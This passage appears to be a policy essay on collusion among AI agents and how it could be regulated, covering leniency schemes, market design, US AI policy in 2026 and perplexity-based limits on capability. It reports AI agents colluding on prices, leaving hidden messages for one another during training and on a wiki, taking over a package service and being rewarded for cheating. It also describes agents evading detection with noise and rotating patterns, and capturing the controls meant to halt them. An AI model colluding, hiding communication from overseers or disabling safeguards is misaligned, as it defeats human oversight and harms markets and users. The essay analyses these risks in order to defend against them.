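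Leniency gives cartel members a reason to betray one another. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Banerjee (2023) designed a version for pricing algorithms. If a seller is the first to undercut a cartel and the others cut their prices to punish it, the authority tops up its revenue. In the three-seller market from the theory of repeated games, suppose the top-up restores the seller's former share of *M*/3 in every later round. Undercutting is then worth

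$$M+\frac{\delta M}{3(1-\delta)},$$

which is 2*M*/3 more than keeping the price high, whatever the value of δ. Every seller would want to undercut first, so the cartel could not last. If this threat stops cartels from forming, the authority never has to pay. The difficulty is that rivals' prices also fall in ordinary competition, so the authority has to recognise a punishment when it sees one. Agents could also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards.

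Market design can work without punishing anyone. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member break the agreement and win before the others know, whereas in an open auction the others see this at once and can outbid that member. Container shipping companies had been announcing price rises well ahead of time, and the European Commission made them stop publishing price intentions that did not bind them.

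Attribution is one of the main difficulties in applying these methods to AI agents. Investigators may be unable to find the weights or training episode that produced a collusive price, and the firm using the agent may never have asked for one. This makes the model much harder to repair, but it is less of an obstacle to fining the model's owner. The US market access rule already treats brokers this way, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law can hold a firm liable as a single entity. Dividing the penalty is harder when agents from several firms cause a harm that none of the firms could have foreseen.

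An agent's owner can also easily change its identity by copying, retraining or restarting it. If a platform bans Model A, the owner can return with Model A.1, whose parameters differ by 1%. Holding the owner responsible avoids having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. But an owner could also replace the model behind a well-regarded identifier, so an operator would have to retest agents when their models change.

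Collusion and useful cooperation can look alike. Models with similar training may also act the same way without coordinating, like the agents that gave their code branches identical names. An auditor could replay an interaction without the suspected channel and see whether the pattern persists, but would still need to know what independent behaviour looks like. Economists can calculate that for a simple market, but a team of coding agents may have no such baseline.

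Agents can also adapt to detection, for example by adding noise to their prices or rotating between patterns of collusion. Random audits make this harder because the agents can't predict them. The measures can also interfere with each other. An operator that restricts messages to prevent collusion may make it harder for agents to report collusion.

### US policy in December 2026

Governments can change environments directly, as exchange rules and pricing law show, but recent American policy on advanced AI has mostly targeted models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export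 controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A government can therefore restrict a model quickly without a new law, but a withdrawal stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

The White House has also relied on promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form a team that monitors model safety (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. An auditor paid by the company may also hesitate to criticise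 it.

State law goes further in making duties binding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also covers rules abroad, reports signs of a consensus that developers of the most capable models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework sets out how one developer manages its own models, so a marketplace where several developers' agents meet would need separate rules.

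Congress is considering three bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
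- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

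For groups of agents, it matters how early a rule applies. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered that model. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would also test models before internal use. Even that testing might have come too late, because OpenAI's agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training.

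The liability rule in the SAFE draft could encourage both strategies. After an attack like the one in July, a developer might have to pay whether it had trained the model badly or failed to isolate it, so it would have reason to look for the cheapest effective protection. The rule would be harder to apply if agents from several developers caused the harm together.

A law can also miss groups of agents because of how it defines the models it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That definition would not cover a thousand agents running on a model just below the threshold, however much they could do together.

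### Limiting how fast models improve

The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the inputs used to develop them. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

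Companies that want to enforce such a limit need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives a probability of *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

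$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so companies could agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had shown adequate safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

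Perplexity is an even less complete measure of capability when agents work in groups. It measures how well a single model predicts text, so it stays the same if a firm runs a thousand copies, gives them better tools or lets them share notes. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so companies could use it to keep increasing capability under a perplexity limit. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded the internal model behind the July attack for cheating. If a limit led companies to rely more on this kind of training, it could make groups of agents more dangerous, unless the companies first fixed the training tasks.

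A limit on growth would also leave today's models in use, which are already capable enough for an attack like the one in July. But the limit could give platform operators time to build identity checks, reliable logs and halts before more capable agents arrive.

A voluntary limit has some of the same weaknesses as a cartel. Each company gains if its rivals slow down and it doesn't, so the companies must be able to detect violations and respond to them. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also raise problems under competition law, so governments would probably have to take part.

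### A few developers and many environments

Restrictions on leading models are much easier to organise than changes to the environment. Six companies signed the September commitment, and a government can call them all to one meeting, but nobody could gather the owners of every marketplace, codebase and editable web page that agents use. However, open-weight substitutes limit how long the restrictions help.

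But many changes to an environment work without everyone's cooperation. A marketplace that fines collusion protects its own customers even if no other marketplace does. Closing off the places where agents can leave messages is harder, because the agents need only one that stays open, such as the German wiki. Whoever runs the agents is usually best placed to act then, because they can block the agents' access without any website's help. They must then find every route the agents could use to get out, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

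A platform can also act without changing any model. It can require a verified owner for every account, delay price information or limit requests, whichever company developed the agents. If a firm runs an open-weight model and wants it to collude, the developer can't withdraw the model, so only the platform or a government can step in. The platform can usually act sooner because it can change the rules in its software without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

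Giving one operator this much control also makes its systems a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture a market's central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. OpenAI's agents took over their shared package service in June, so this danger is not purely hypothetical. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* adds that the team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. An operator could likewise keep the transaction log on a different system from the controls that halt agents, so that an agent that broke into the controls could not also erase the evidence.
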